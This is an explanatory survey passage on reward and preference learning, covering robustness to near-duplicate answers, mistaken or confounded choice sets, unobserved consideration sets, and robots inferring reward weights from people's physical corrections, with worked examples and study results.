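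The proposed remedy weights each answer by the fraction of the space of possible answers that lies closer to it than to any other answer in the data. The learner multiplies each comparison's contribution to the fit by the weights of both answers. Answers that are close together therefore each count for less, as similar trajectories do in LESS. In the example, c and its copy would share the weight that c had alone, and a would stay in first place. Procaccia and colleagues prove that this weighted estimator is robust to approximate clones, provided that people's rewards change at a limited rate as the distance between answers grows. If the answers are evenly spread, it gives the same result as the standard method.

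In a small example from the paper, three answers are at corners of a unit square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. When a near-copy of the third is added at (0.9,1), the first two weights fall only to 0.34 and 0.24, so the new answer takes most of its weight from the third, as intended. But the two similar answers split their weight very unevenly, with 0.395 for the new one and 0.025 for the original. This hardly matters with plenty of data, because people judge the two almost identically, but with few comparisons the result depends heavily on the noise in the new answer's comparisons.

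### Describing Paris

To try the method on text, Procaccia and colleagues had gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of Paris focused on food, art or romance. The same model also played three types of tourist, whose proportions and pattern of preferences matched those of the groups in the example, with romance as a, art as b and food as c. A second dataset added descriptions focused on restaurants, to serve as near-copies of the food descriptions. Each dataset had 1,000 comparisons.

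Under the standard method, romance earned the highest average reward in the first dataset and art in the second, while the average rewards stayed roughly the same under the weighted method. The results are averages over 20 training runs, so a single lucky run can't explain the difference.

The researchers chose the population to bring out the effect, so the experiment can't show how often it occurs. They acknowledge this, and add that ordinary answers to "Describe Paris" would probably not fall into such distinct categories.

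### Who decides which answers are similar

To use the weighted method, the designer has to choose how to represent each answer as numbers, how to measure the distance between answers, and where to bound the space of possible answers, because annotators supply none of these. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey co-written by the method's three creators, acknowledges that the guarantee holds only relative to these choices. The designer no longer has to find duplicates but has to specify when two answers count as close.

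This is hard to do for text. "Take 500 mg" and "take 5,000 mg" are almost the same string and may have similar embeddings, but one of them could kill the reader. The proof can handle such a pair only if rewards are allowed to change very fast with distance, and the guarantee then covers only answers that are much closer together. A brief answer and a chatty one may be far apart in the embedding even if they tell the reader the same thing.

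The Paris experiment represented each description with up to 1,500 numbers and took a cube in that many dimensions as the space of possible answers. The researchers estimated the weights by drawing 100,000 random points and finding the nearest description to each. They concede that much of the cube may not correspond to any reasonable answer. Romance still came first in both datasets when they used a tighter boundary around the observed descriptions, which is reassuring for this case.

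The theory also assumes many comparisons for every pair of answers, but a new chatbot answer typically appears in only one comparison. Procaccia and colleagues suggest first grouping answers into clusters, though this requires someone to define the clusters.

Later work has made the weights easier to compute. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, construct weights that work with any distance measure and need no boundary around the space. For a given radius, they link every pair of items within that distance of each other. Items with exactly the same links form a group, every group gets an equal share of the weight, and its members divide that share equally. Averaging over many radii removes the need to pick a single cut-off. However many near-copies somebody adds, the total weight they can gain stays below a bound that depends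 on how far apart the copies are. The main application is social-media feeds, where campaigns post thousands of variations on one claim. The user must still choose the distance measure, which is the hardest part of the problem for chatbots.

Another approach, described by Halpern and colleagues, uses maximal lotteries instead of giving each answer a single score. A maximal lottery is a random mix of answers that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, on average. Exact copies of an answer don't affect the outcome, but approximate copies can, however close they are.

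### Learning similarity from lists of three

Longer lists are harmful only to a learner that assumes IIA. A learner with a better model can use them to detect near-duplicate options that pairs alone can't identify. In the pet example, people split 50 to 50 on every pair drawn from "dog", "cat" and "feline". They would do the same with three unrelated words of equal appeal. Only a list with all three words distinguishes the two cases, because people then choose "dog" 1/2 of the time instead of the 1/3 expected if the words were unrelated.

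Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this for the correlated probit model in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*. In this model, each person's rewards have bell-shaped random variation, and the rewards of different options can rise and fall together. Pairwise choices can never determine which options' rewards move together, but enough choices of the best of three options can. The learner can therefore infer similarity from people's choices without being given a distance between options.

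The researchers tested this by giving their models a person's ranking of four options and having them predict which of two others the person would prefer. In simulations with equally popular but strongly correlated options, the logit model and a probit model trained on pairs were right 50% of the time, while a probit model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. The gains were much smaller on real preferences. In a survey where everyone ranked the same types of sushi, the best-of-three model was right 68% of the time and the logit model 66%. On ratings of jokes and films, their accuracy differed by no more than about a percentage point.

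The correlations made sense; for example, people who liked *Spider-Man* tended to like its sequel. For a menu of two types of sushi, the logit model picked two kinds of tuna, which largely please the same people, while the best-of-three model picked tuna and sea urchin.

The method needs far more data than chatbot developers usually collect on each answer. Every pair of options has to appear together in many lists, and a thousand answers form about half a million pairs. A reward model for chatbots would have to predict the correlations between answers from their text. When Cherapanamjeri and colleagues described films by language-model embeddings instead of treating each film separately, the best-of-three model did only as well as the logit model.

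## A shopper who never saw the cheaper product

A supermarket sells two packets of peanuts. One has flashy packaging, while the other looks dull but is cheaper and contains more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, call this kind of error choice set misspecification.

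Suppose the robot thinks a shopper is equally likely to be thrifty or showy. A thrifty shopper values the dull packet one unit of reward more than the flashy one, and a showy shopper values it one unit less. If both packets are in the choice set and β = 1, a showy shopper buys the flashy packet 73% of the time and a thrifty one 27% of the time. One flashy purchase therefore raises the probability that the shopper is showy from 50% to 73%, and five raise it to 99%. If only the flashy packet is in the choice set, both kinds of shopper are certain to buy it, and the probability stays at 50% after any number of purchases.

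Partial attention causes the same problem. Thrifty shoppers who notice the dull packet one time in five buy the flashy one 85% of the time. Suppose a learner assumes that they always compare both packets. It will estimate that the flashy packet is worth 1.76 units more to them than the dull one, when it is worth one unit less.

### Five kinds of mistaken choice set

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by how the robot's assumed choice set relates to the person's real one, and by whether the best option in either set was available to the person. They leave out cases where the person picks something outside the assumed set, since the robot would then detect its mistake and could fall back on safe behaviour.

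The table illustrates the five classes with jars of peanuts. A shopper who likes peanuts sees jars of 200 g and 300 g and buys the larger one. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the shopper likes peanuts, gaining one unit of reward per 100 g, or dislikes them, losing one unit per 100 g. With the correct choice set and β = 1, it would infer a 73% probability that the shopper likes peanuts.

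| Class | Robot's set compared with the person's | Best option belongs to | Jars the robot assumes | Probability of a liking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller | Both sets | 300 g | 50% |
| A2 | Larger | Both sets | 100, 200 and 300 g | 88% |
| A3 | Partly overlapping | Both sets | 100 and 300 g | 88% |
| B2 | Larger | Robot's set only | 200, 300 and 400 g | 50% |
| B3 | Partly overlapping | Robot's set only | 300, 400 and 500 g | 12% |

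There is no class B1, because a smaller set can't contain an option that the person lacks. In the A2 row the mistake helps, because the robot infers that the shopper rejected a 100 g jar, which they never saw but would have rejected. In the B2 row the robot counts the missing 400 g jar as evidence against a liking for peanuts. The thrifty shopper with the flashy packet is also a B2 case.

### Lava, goals and regret

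Freedman and colleagues tested the classes in four simulated grids of 20 × 20 squares, some of which contained lava. A robot starts in the upper-left corner and has up to 35 moves to reach a goal in the lower-right corner. The reward depends on the lava it touches, whether it reaches the goal and how many steps it takes. The robot knows the weight on the goal and must infer the weights on lava and steps from one demonstration. For each class, the researchers drew 24 random pairs of choice sets, six in each grid. The simulated person always demonstrated the best route in their own set.

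The robot interpreted each demonstration twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the mistaken one. The researchers compared the results on two measures. Entropy change is the difference in how widely the robot spreads its belief over the candidate reward functions, and a positive value means the mistake made the robot overconfident. Regret is the reward the robot loses by acting on the mistaken inference instead of the correct one, and it is negative when the mistake helps.

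The median regret was zero in every class, so a mistaken choice set often did no harm. The means were 0.04 for A1, −0.04 for A2, −0.001 for A3, 0.228 for B2 and 2.059 for B3. The largest regret was 24.7 in B3, compared with 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2. That single case accounts for about half of the B3 mean, so B3 looks like a small risk of a very large loss rather than a steady loss.

The robot tended to be overconfident in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2. The results for A1 and A2 are reversed in the jar example, so whether the robot is overconfident or underconfident depends on the options. If an extra route is almost as good as the chosen one under the true reward function and poor under the others, including it lowers the probability of that function.

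The random choice sets don't represent mistakes that people typically make, so the researchers added a fifth grid with a more realistic one. The simulated person thinks a route has to end at the goal, so they consider only routes that do. Every such route in their choice set crosses lava. The robot treats the goal as one feature among several and also considers a route that avoids the lava but never reaches the goal. It wrongly assumes that the person rejected this route, and its regret is 0.666. This is one constructed case, but it shows that a single unconsidered route can mislead the robot.

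### Why some mistakes cancel out

Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected regret is zero if the person picks the same option from either choice set and swapping the robot's set with the person's gives an equally likely situation. Suppose the robot earns 10 when it interprets the choice with set X and 8 when it uses set Y. Its regret is 2 if the person's real set is X and the robot assumes Y, and −2 if the sets are swapped. The two situations are equally likely, so the regrets average to zero.

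This explains why the A1 and A2 results mirror each other exactly. Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced, because a robot with a shop's full catalogue will often include products the shopper missed and will seldom leave out products the shopper considered. Zero expected regret also means only that the robot does as well as one given the real choice set, which may itself have learned little.

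Class B3 can reverse the inference because the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot's set. In one grid, the person had two poor routes and picked the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contained that route and several others that were shorter and touched less lava, so the robot concluded that the person wanted long routes through lava, which was the opposite of the truth.

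In B2 the robot's set includes every option the person had, so it contains at least one that the person really rejected, unless the person had only one option, like the peanut shopper. Such a person's purchase can therefore invert the inference too.

### Too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards a large choice set, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. In the last row of the table, adding the 200 g jar that the shopper rejected raises the probability of a liking from 12% to 27%, but the robot still wrongly treats a liking as unlikely.

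Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. They consider a person who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The controls are so awkward that the person can't avoid spilling at least 75% of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have shown it any trajectory infers that they want to spill coffee.

Jonnavittula and Losey prove that, when people are perfectly rational, a robot that assumes too large a choice set can become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that assumes too small a set at worst learns nothing. Every alternative in the smaller set is one the person could have chosen and didn't, so the robot is right to infer that the person liked it no better than their actual choice.

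The two recommendations address different mistakes, because a larger choice set restores options the person rejected and a smaller one removes options that were unavailable to them. With the jars, the best correction does both. But the robot doesn't know which options belong to which group, and waiting for people to reveal their choice set takes too long. For example, if a fairly rational person (β = 5) can either tilt the cup or flip it over, there is at most a 29% chance that they will flip it even once in 50 demonstrations.

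Jonnavittula and Losey therefore build the choice set from the demonstration itself. Their program adds versions with small random deviations, fewer joystick inputs or steadier inputs, assuming that anyone who managed the original could have produced these too. Ten students used this method to teach a seven-jointed arm three tasks. The robot estimated the reward weights more accurately, and lost less reward, than under the assumption that people could demonstrate any trajectory. The researchers had designed the tasks so that nobody could demonstrate the motion they wanted, which favours a method that accounts for such limits.

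### When tastes decide what people see

A learner can know which options each person saw and still misjudge what they want. Online shops choose what to display by guessing what each customer likes, so people with different tastes see different lists. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) calls the resulting distortion choice set confounding. It can arise only if people's tastes differ and those tastes affect which lists they see.

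In their example, a quarter of the population are cat people, who choose a dog over a cat 25% of the time. The rest are dog people, who choose a dog 75% of the time. Some people are offered only a cat and a dog, and others are also offered a fish, which doesn't change anybody's choice. Three quarters of cat people are offered only the cat and the dog, compared with a quarter of dog people.

If everyone saw the same list, 62.5% would choose a dog. In the data, 50% choose a dog from the short list and 70% from the long one. A learner could conclude that adding fish to the list makes dogs more attractive, when the long list draws more dog people.

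Tomlinson and colleagues prove that confounding can produce any pattern of choices, even if each person follows a logit model. This can happen if a different type of person sees each list and each type's tastes match the choices made from that list. A violation of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in confounded data therefore doesn't prove that people treat similar options as a group, or that one option changes the appeal of another.

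### Weighting each choice by how unusual the list was

Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance by giving more weight to people who saw a list that was unusual for someone like them. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the probability that a person with given traits sees each list.
2. Give each observed choice a weight of 1 / (number of different lists × probability that this person would see this list).
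3. Fit the choice model, multiplying each choice's contribution to the log-likelihood by its weight.

For 64 people in the pet example, the calculation looks like this:

| Group and list | People | Choose a dog | Weight | Weighted people | Weighted dog choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat people, short list | 12 | 3 | 2/3 | 8 | 2 |
| Dog people, short list | 12 | 9 | 2 | 24 | 18 |
| Cat people, long list | 4 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 2 |
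| Dog people, long list | 36 | 27 | 2/3 | 24 | 18 |

After weighting, each list has 20 dog choices among 32 people, which is the correct 62.5%. The apparent effect of the fish disappears.

The method works only if the recorded traits account for any link between a person's tastes and the list they see. Tomlinson and colleagues call this choice set ignorability. It is plausible if the analyst has the same data as the recommender system that made the lists, and much less plausible if people made their own lists by browsing. Every kind of person must also have some chance of seeing every list. If only 1% of dog people saw the short list, each of them would get a weight of 50, and a few chance choices could dominate the result. The estimated probabilities of seeing each list must also be right.

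### Adjusting for the chooser's traits

The alternative is to include the traits in the reward function. In the pet example, the learner would fit separate rewards for cat people and dog people. It would find that, on both lists, cat people choose a dog 25% of the time and dog people 75% of the time, so the fish has no effect.

This gives correct predictions for each kind of person, whereas weighting corrects only the population's average. It also requires more, because the choice model must have the right form and the traits must capture every difference in taste that affects the choice, which Tomlinson and colleagues call preference ignorability. A hotel site is unlikely to know everything that makes a guest prefer one hotel, though it may know everything its own program used to select the hotels.

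Analysts can also use both methods by fitting a model to weighted data and including traits in it. This approach, called doubly robust, gives correct population averages if the assumptions of weighting hold, and correct individual predictions if those of trait adjustment hold. It fails if neither set holds, and the weights make its estimates noisier. Tomlinson and colleagues therefore suggest using a single method when one set of assumptions is clearly credible.

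They tested the methods on simulated choices among 20 items. The more the lists depended on people's tastes, the better the unadjusted models predicted choices from similar lists, and the worse they predicted choices from random lists. A developer who tests a model only on more data from the same shop would therefore miss the problem. Weighting improved the simpler models' predictions on random lists, but a correctly specified model with traits did well without it.

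### Commuters and hotel guests

Tomlinson and colleagues then examined surveys of how San Francisco residents travel to work. Among 1,661 residents who could drive alone, share a car or take public transport, 72% drove alone. Among 829 who could also cycle, 83% drove alone. If everyone followed a logit model and the options people had didn't depend on their tastes, an extra option could only reduce the share choosing each of the others. So either the option of cycling makes driving more attractive, or the people who have that option differ from those who don't.

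The evidence favours the second explanation. When the model allowed options to affect one another's rewards, its log-likelihood, a measure of fit, rose by 85. Once the model included the residents' traits, the same change added only 20, which could be due to chance (p = 0.08). For shopping trips, the gain fell from 96 to 29 (p = 0.36). Earlier researchers had used traits to make the lists themselves, counting walking as an option if the destination was less than four miles away, and driving if the resident had a licence and a car in the household.

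Adjusting for traits made little difference in data from the travel site Expedia, where the gain from such interactions fell only from 2,345 to 2,294. The recorded traits, such as the number of children and the length of stay, are poor predictors of taste in hotels. They probably better predict which hotels the site displayed, so Tomlinson and colleagues also tried weighting.

The estimated dislike of high prices then shrank considerably in all four models they fitted. They suggest that if the site already selects hotels that suit a guest, the guest can take the cheapest, which makes price look more important than it is. Weighting also raised the simplest model's log-likelihood from about −839,500 to −786,700, while switching to the most complex model without weighting raised it by only about 3,500. But weighting changes the data the models have to fit, and nobody checked the result by showing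 guests random lists.

### Recorded lists without recorded traits

When the data include the lists but nothing about the people, the lists offer clues about taste. Tomlinson and colleagues grouped sessions in an online shop by the products people viewed and fitted a separate logit model to each group. These models described purchases better than models fitted to random groups or a mixture model with groups based on purchases alone. The method can predict choices from new lists only for people already in the data.

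*Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (Wang, 2026) shows that counting how often each list appears also helps. In the paper's example, half of a delivery app's users prefer a sushi restaurant and half prefer a pizzeria. The app adds a second, expensive sushi restaurant to 90% of the sushi lovers' lists and 10% of the pizza lovers' lists. Nobody orders from the expensive restaurant. Users choose the first sushi restaurant 10% of the time when the second is not listed and 90% of the time when it is.

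Each list accounts for half of the data, so 5% of all users chose the first sushi restaurant from the short list and 45% chose it from the long one. Exactly half of users therefore prefer it to the pizzeria. If everyone saw the long list, the first sushi restaurant's share would be between 45% and 50%, because the 5% who chose it from the short list might have preferred the expensive restaurant. The range is wider in less tidy cases. Wang proves that data from several markets can give an exact answer if tastes differ enough between the markets and the same rule assigns the lists in all of them. That rule may depend on a person's tastes only through the option they would pick from the list.

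### When nobody recorded what people saw

The problem is harder when only the purchase is recorded. If shoppers buy the flashy peanuts 85% of the time, they may compare both packets and prefer the flashy one by 1.76 units, or they may prefer the dull one by one unit but notice it only one time in five. Both explanations fit the purchases perfectly. Analysts can treat the choice set (the products a shopper noticed) as unknown and average over the possibilities, but ten products allow 1,023 sets.

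Repeated choices can narrow down which products a person considers. Someone who switches between the same two cereals for months probably considers only those two. *Identification and Estimation of Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Choice Sets* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2019) proves that at least three choices per person can reveal both choice sets and preferences, provided that each person's set stays the same and that there are either few possible sets or a long record of choices. In data on US breakfast cereal purchases, ignoring the differences between choice sets biased estimates of how strongly people respond to prices. Transport researchers sometimes use a simpler method and treat a traveller's past choices as the choice set, as described in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set* (2026).

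Price changes are another source of evidence. Suppose insurance plans renew automatically unless customers switch. If customers compare all plans, raising the price of their current plan by $100 should make as many of them switch as cutting every rival's price by $100. Customers who look around only when their own plan gets worse will respond to the increase but hardly notice the cuts.

*What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses this asymmetry to estimate how often people consider each option. In a laboratory test, participants chose from known subsets of ten goods, and the method accurately estimated from their choices alone how often each good was available. But *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) shows that people who compare everything can also respond asymmetrically if their preferences between products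 change with their income. So an asymmetry is evidence of inattention only under further assumptions about preferences.

Some analysts accept a range of answers instead. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (2019) assumes only that each choice set has some minimum size and finds which preferences are compatible with the data. Applied to car insurance, the method shows that more than three in four households must have chosen from a limited set of deductibles.

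An analyst doesn't always need to separate taste from attention. Bhattacharya and Martin prove that an analyst who knows how demand varies with prices and income can calculate how much a price change helps or harms consumers, without knowing which products they considered, as long as the price change doesn't alter their choice sets. This is enough to evaluate a tax on peanuts, but it doesn't help a robot that does the shopping, because the robot has to pick the packet the shopper would prefer after seeing both.

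Chatbot developers know which answers an annotator received, but not what the annotator noticed. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by multiplying the true difference in reward by an attention factor that varies between comparisons. If a subtle error makes one answer two units worse than the other and the attention factor is 0.1, annotators prefer the better answer only 55% of the time, so a standard reward model treats the two as nearly equal. Xing proves that preference labels alone can't distinguish a small difference from a large one that people overlooked.

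The most direct remedy is to ask people what they considered, or to watch them choose. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot could check its assumed choice set with the person. Researchers have also used surveys and eye tracking, although someone may look at a packet without considering it. In a visual comparison experiment that Xing analysed, response times contained information that individual labels lacked about the size of the difference.

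## A push on a robot arm that changes several things at once

A robot arm is carrying a cup of coffee to a table. The person sitting beside it thinks the cup is too high and pushes the arm down. The push also tilts the cup and moves it towards them, because few people can move a seven-jointed arm in exactly one direction. The robot has to work out which of these changes the person wanted.

Most robots would learn nothing from the push. They usually run impedance control, which makes the arm give way like a spring and return to its planned path when the person lets go. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function. The push, like other corrections, is an implicit choice among the ones the person could have given, but the robot must interpret it while the arm is still moving.

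### From a push to new weights

The robot first estimates the trajectory the person had in mind. A push acts at one moment, so the robot spreads its effect along the planned trajectory ξ_r:

ξ_h = ξ_r + μ·A⁻¹·U.

U holds the force of the push at the current moment and zeros at all other times, and μ sets the size of the change. The matrix A links each point of the trajectory to its neighbours, so the trajectory bends smoothly while its two ends stay in place. Without A, the push would move only a single point. Losey and colleagues call ξ_h the intended trajectory.

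Next, the robot adds up each feature along both trajectories. If Φ stands for these totals, the feature difference is ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_h) − Φ(ξ_r). To connect it to the weights θ, the researchers use a logit model with a penalty for effort:

P(ξ_h | ξ_r, θ) ∝ exp(θ·Φ(ξ_h) − λ‖ξ_h − ξ_r‖²).

The denominator covers every trajectory the person might have intended, which takes too long to calculate during a push. The researchers replace it with the exponentiated reward of the robot's own plan. The log-probability then equals θ·ΔΦ plus a term that doesn't depend on the weights. With a bell-shaped prior of variance α around the current weights θ̂, the most probable new weights maximise

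θ·ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂‖² / 2α.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the all-at-once update:

θ_new = θ̂ + α·ΔΦ.

The robot changes each weight in proportion to how much the push changed its feature. An ordinary logit learner compares the chosen option with the average across the choice set, but here the robot's plan replaces that average. The robot then replans the rest of its motion with the new weights.

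These shortcuts worsened the robot's performance only slightly in a small simulation. Its normalised regret was 0.62, compared with 0.55 for a slower method that kept a full set of beliefs about the weights.

### Credit for changes nobody intended

In the example below, the person only wants the cup closer to the table. The robot starts with a weight of −0.5 on tilting the cup and 0 on each of the other two features. The learning rate α is 1.

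| Feature | Planned motion | Intended trajectory | Difference | Old weight | All at once | One at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the table | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Tilt of the cup | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.4 | −0.5 |
| Closeness to the person | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The all-at-once update correctly raises the weight on closeness to the table. It also gives closeness to the person a spurious weight of 0.2 and makes the robot less careful about tilting the cup. More pushes of the same kind don't help, because each one adds 0.4 to the first weight and 0.2 to the third. The person has to notice the mistake and push the cup away again.

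### Updating one weight at a time

The alternative rule assumes that the person means to correct only one weight at any given moment. If that is weight i, a perfect push would produce the trajectory that the robot itself would plan after a small change in weight i. The features would then change in the direction

J_i = ∂Φ(ξ_r) / ∂θ_i.

Real pushes follow this direction only roughly, so the model makes a feature difference more probable the more it overlaps with J_i:

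P(ΔΦ | i) ∝ exp(|J_i·ΔΦ|).

The absolute value allows for people who want less of a feature as well as those who want more. The robot picks the feature i with the largest overlap.

Since J_i is hard to calculate in real time, Losey and colleagues assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. J_i then has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere, and the overlap is the size of the change in feature i. So the robot finds the feature that changed most, adds α times that change to that feature's weight, and leaves the other weights unchanged. In the example, it updates only the weight on closeness to the table.

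The comparison makes sense only if the features have similar scales, so the researchers normalise them. If a designer stretched the scale for closeness to the person by a factor of 2.5, the push would change that feature by 0.5 and the robot would update the wrong weight.

### Tests in simulation and with people

When a simulated person gave perfect pushes, both rules learned the correct weights. The researchers then simulated someone who wanted the cup lower but tended to pull it towards their body by accident. This person corrected the all-at-once robot during 5.24 timesteps on average and the one-at-a-time robot during 3.56. With the all-at-once robot, they spent some effort undoing what they had taught it by mistake.

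In the first of two studies with a real arm, ten people corrected a robot that tilted the cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it used impedance control, and the robot's motion was closer to the ideal (p < 0.0001 for all three). On seven-point scales, they rated the learning robot better than impedance control for understanding (5.1 against 1.7), needing little effort (5.1 against 1.25) and collaboration (4.8 against 1.8). They did not find it significantly more predictable. Each task had only one weight to correct, so this study can't show which update is better.

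A second study, with 12 people, compared the two updates. In one task the robot carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. The table shows how the one-at-a-time update did relative to the all-at-once update.

| Measure | Only the height was wrong | Height and angle were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and true weights | No significant difference | Better |
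| Cup angle under the final weights | Better | Better |
| Height under the final weights | Worse | Better |
| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer | Fewer |
| Force and time spent pushing | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Participants thought the one-at-a-time robot was better at learning what they had meant to correct (p = 0.031) and less likely to need undoing (p < 0.01), but they did not feel significantly more successful at teaching it. The researchers had told them which rule the robot was using, so they could adapt their pushes to it, and this knowledge may have influenced their ratings. All but one participant had a technical background.

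### When the largest change is the wrong one

The robot left the weight on height unchanged whenever a push turned the cup more than it lowered it, which may explain the worse result for height in the simpler task.

The rule also loses information when a person means to change two things together. If someone lowers the cup by 0.4 and straightens it by 0.3 in one push, the robot learns only about height, and the person has to correct the angle separately. With the all-at-once update, the robot would have learned about both. The rule still did well in the study's two-feature task, probably because people could correct the height and the angle at different moments.

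The outcome is worse if a side effect is larger than the intended change. Someone who straightens the cup by 0.2 may also lower the arm by 0.3. The robot then updates only the weight on height, which the person was happy with.

### Pushes that no known feature explains

Both updates assume that the robot's list of features includes the one the person cares about. If the list leaves out distance to people, and somebody pushes the arm away from their face and lowers it slightly, the robot will conclude that they want the cup nearer the table. Updating only one feature doesn't prevent this mistake.

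Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, look at how efficient the push was. Someone who wants the cup lower will push down. Someone who pushes mostly sideways and happens to lower the cup has used more force than lowering it required, so they probably wanted something else. The robot calculates the smallest push u* that would have produced the same values of the known features, and compares it with the actual push u:

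β̂ = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions of the push, which is seven for this arm. If the actual push has a squared size of 10, β̂ is 3.5 when the smallest push has a squared size of 9, and 0.44 when it has 2. β̂ is the rationality coefficient of the logit model, but here a low value suggests that the robot's features explain the push poorly, even if the person acted sensibly.

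The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the push was about a known feature, and scales the update accordingly:

θ_new = θ̂ + α·w·ΔΦ.

The factor w lies between 0 and 1 and rises with that probability. It also depends on how well the new weights explain the push, so the robot has to solve the equation numerically. At w = 1, the equation gives the all-at-once update. At w = 0.1, a weight that would have changed by 0.4 changes by 0.04.

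To calibrate the probabilities, the researchers asked 12 people to correct the cup's height, angle or distance from them. They then analysed the recorded pushes with different lists of known features, so the same push could be relevant under one list and irrelevant under another. β̂ was significantly higher for relevant pushes (p = 0.0017). Irrelevant pushes still changed the known features noticeably, so an ordinary learner would have drawn conclusions from them.

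A live study, also with 12 people, compared the weighted update with the all-at-once update. When the robot lacked the feature people were correcting, the weighted update led to lower regret (p = 0.001). When the robot had the feature, regret did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the weighted update (p = 0.0046).

A robot that ignores a push avoids learning the wrong thing from it, but still doesn't learn what the person wanted. The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing from the robot's list. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) concede that a robot may explain a push fairly well with the wrong features, especially if it has many to choose from. Only further input can then reveal the mistake.

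### Pushes that make sense only together

Sometimes a person has to make one thing worse to improve another. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a full grocery bag towards a wet part of a table. A person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing the first arm towards the dry side squeezes the bag, and pushing the second arm the same way restores its shape. If the robot interprets the first push separately from the second, it will infer that the person doesn't mind a squashed bag.

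Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K pushes under each candidate set of weights:

D(θ) = [sum over pushes t of δ^(K−t)·R(ξ_t; θ)] − γ·[sum of ‖a_t‖²].

R(ξ_t; θ) is the reward of the trajectory after push t, and a_t is the push itself. The factor δ reduces the influence of earlier pushes, and γ sets the cost of effort. The robot then compares this score with the best that any K pushes could have achieved under the same weights:

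P(pushes | θ) ≈ exp(D(θ)) / exp(max D(θ)).

If the person cares about both the destination and the bag, even the best sequence squeezes the bag for a moment, so the squeeze is weak evidence against that hypothesis. If they cared only about the destination, restoring the bag's shape would be wasted effort, which makes that hypothesis less likely. Finding the best sequence is slow, so the researchers calculate its score in advance for a sample of weights.

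Nine people tried this with two real arms, in five episodes each. The robot had to identify the right reward function out of three. It succeeded 82% of the time when it considered the pushes as a sequence and 31% when it treated each push independently, about the same as guessing. A robot that waited for the final trajectory was right 53% of the time.

In a simulated navigation task with 15 people, learning only from the final trajectory worked about as well as using the sequence of corrections with one robot, but much worse with two. The sequence is therefore most useful when people can't fix everything by the end. Choosing among three prepared reward functions is much easier than estimating weights from scratch.

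The robot's behaviour before a push is informative too. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analysed 876 corrections from 120 people, assuming that the robot's behaviour seemed steadily worse to them until they stepped in. Preferences from the period before the correction were especially useful for predicting when people would intervene, and comparing the corrected motion with the planned one was especially useful for inferring the goal. A model combining both sources did about as well on each task as the better source alone, but the study did not test whether it improves a robot's behaviour.

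### Teaching the missing feature

When β̂ is low, the robot can ask the person to teach it the feature it lacks. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), the person does this with feature traces. To teach distance from a laptop, they place the arm above the laptop and move it away until they are comfortable with the distance. The feature should weaken at every step, so each state should have a higher feature value than all later ones. A trace with 39 states, the average in the experiments, gives 741 comparisons.

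A neural network learns the feature from these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model. The robot adds the feature to its list with a weight of zero, then reinterprets the original push with the one-at-a-time rule. The new feature is normally the one that changed most, so the robot attributes the push to it.

In three tasks on a real arm, this gave more accurate rewards than learning from full demonstrations. Twelve people then taught features in a simulator, with ten traces per feature, and their results were much closer to an expert's than to an untrained network's. However, the researchers had told them which features to teach. Training on both positions and orientations worked poorly because the inputs were correlated, so the researchers used only one or the other for each feature.

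*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to cases where people teach every feature of the reward from scratch. The extended method usually beat learning from demonstrations alone, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation.

Other methods use language. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses what a person says while pushing the robot to help determine which weights change. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model writes code for a missing feature. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), the robot names the feature it is unsure about and requests demonstrations.

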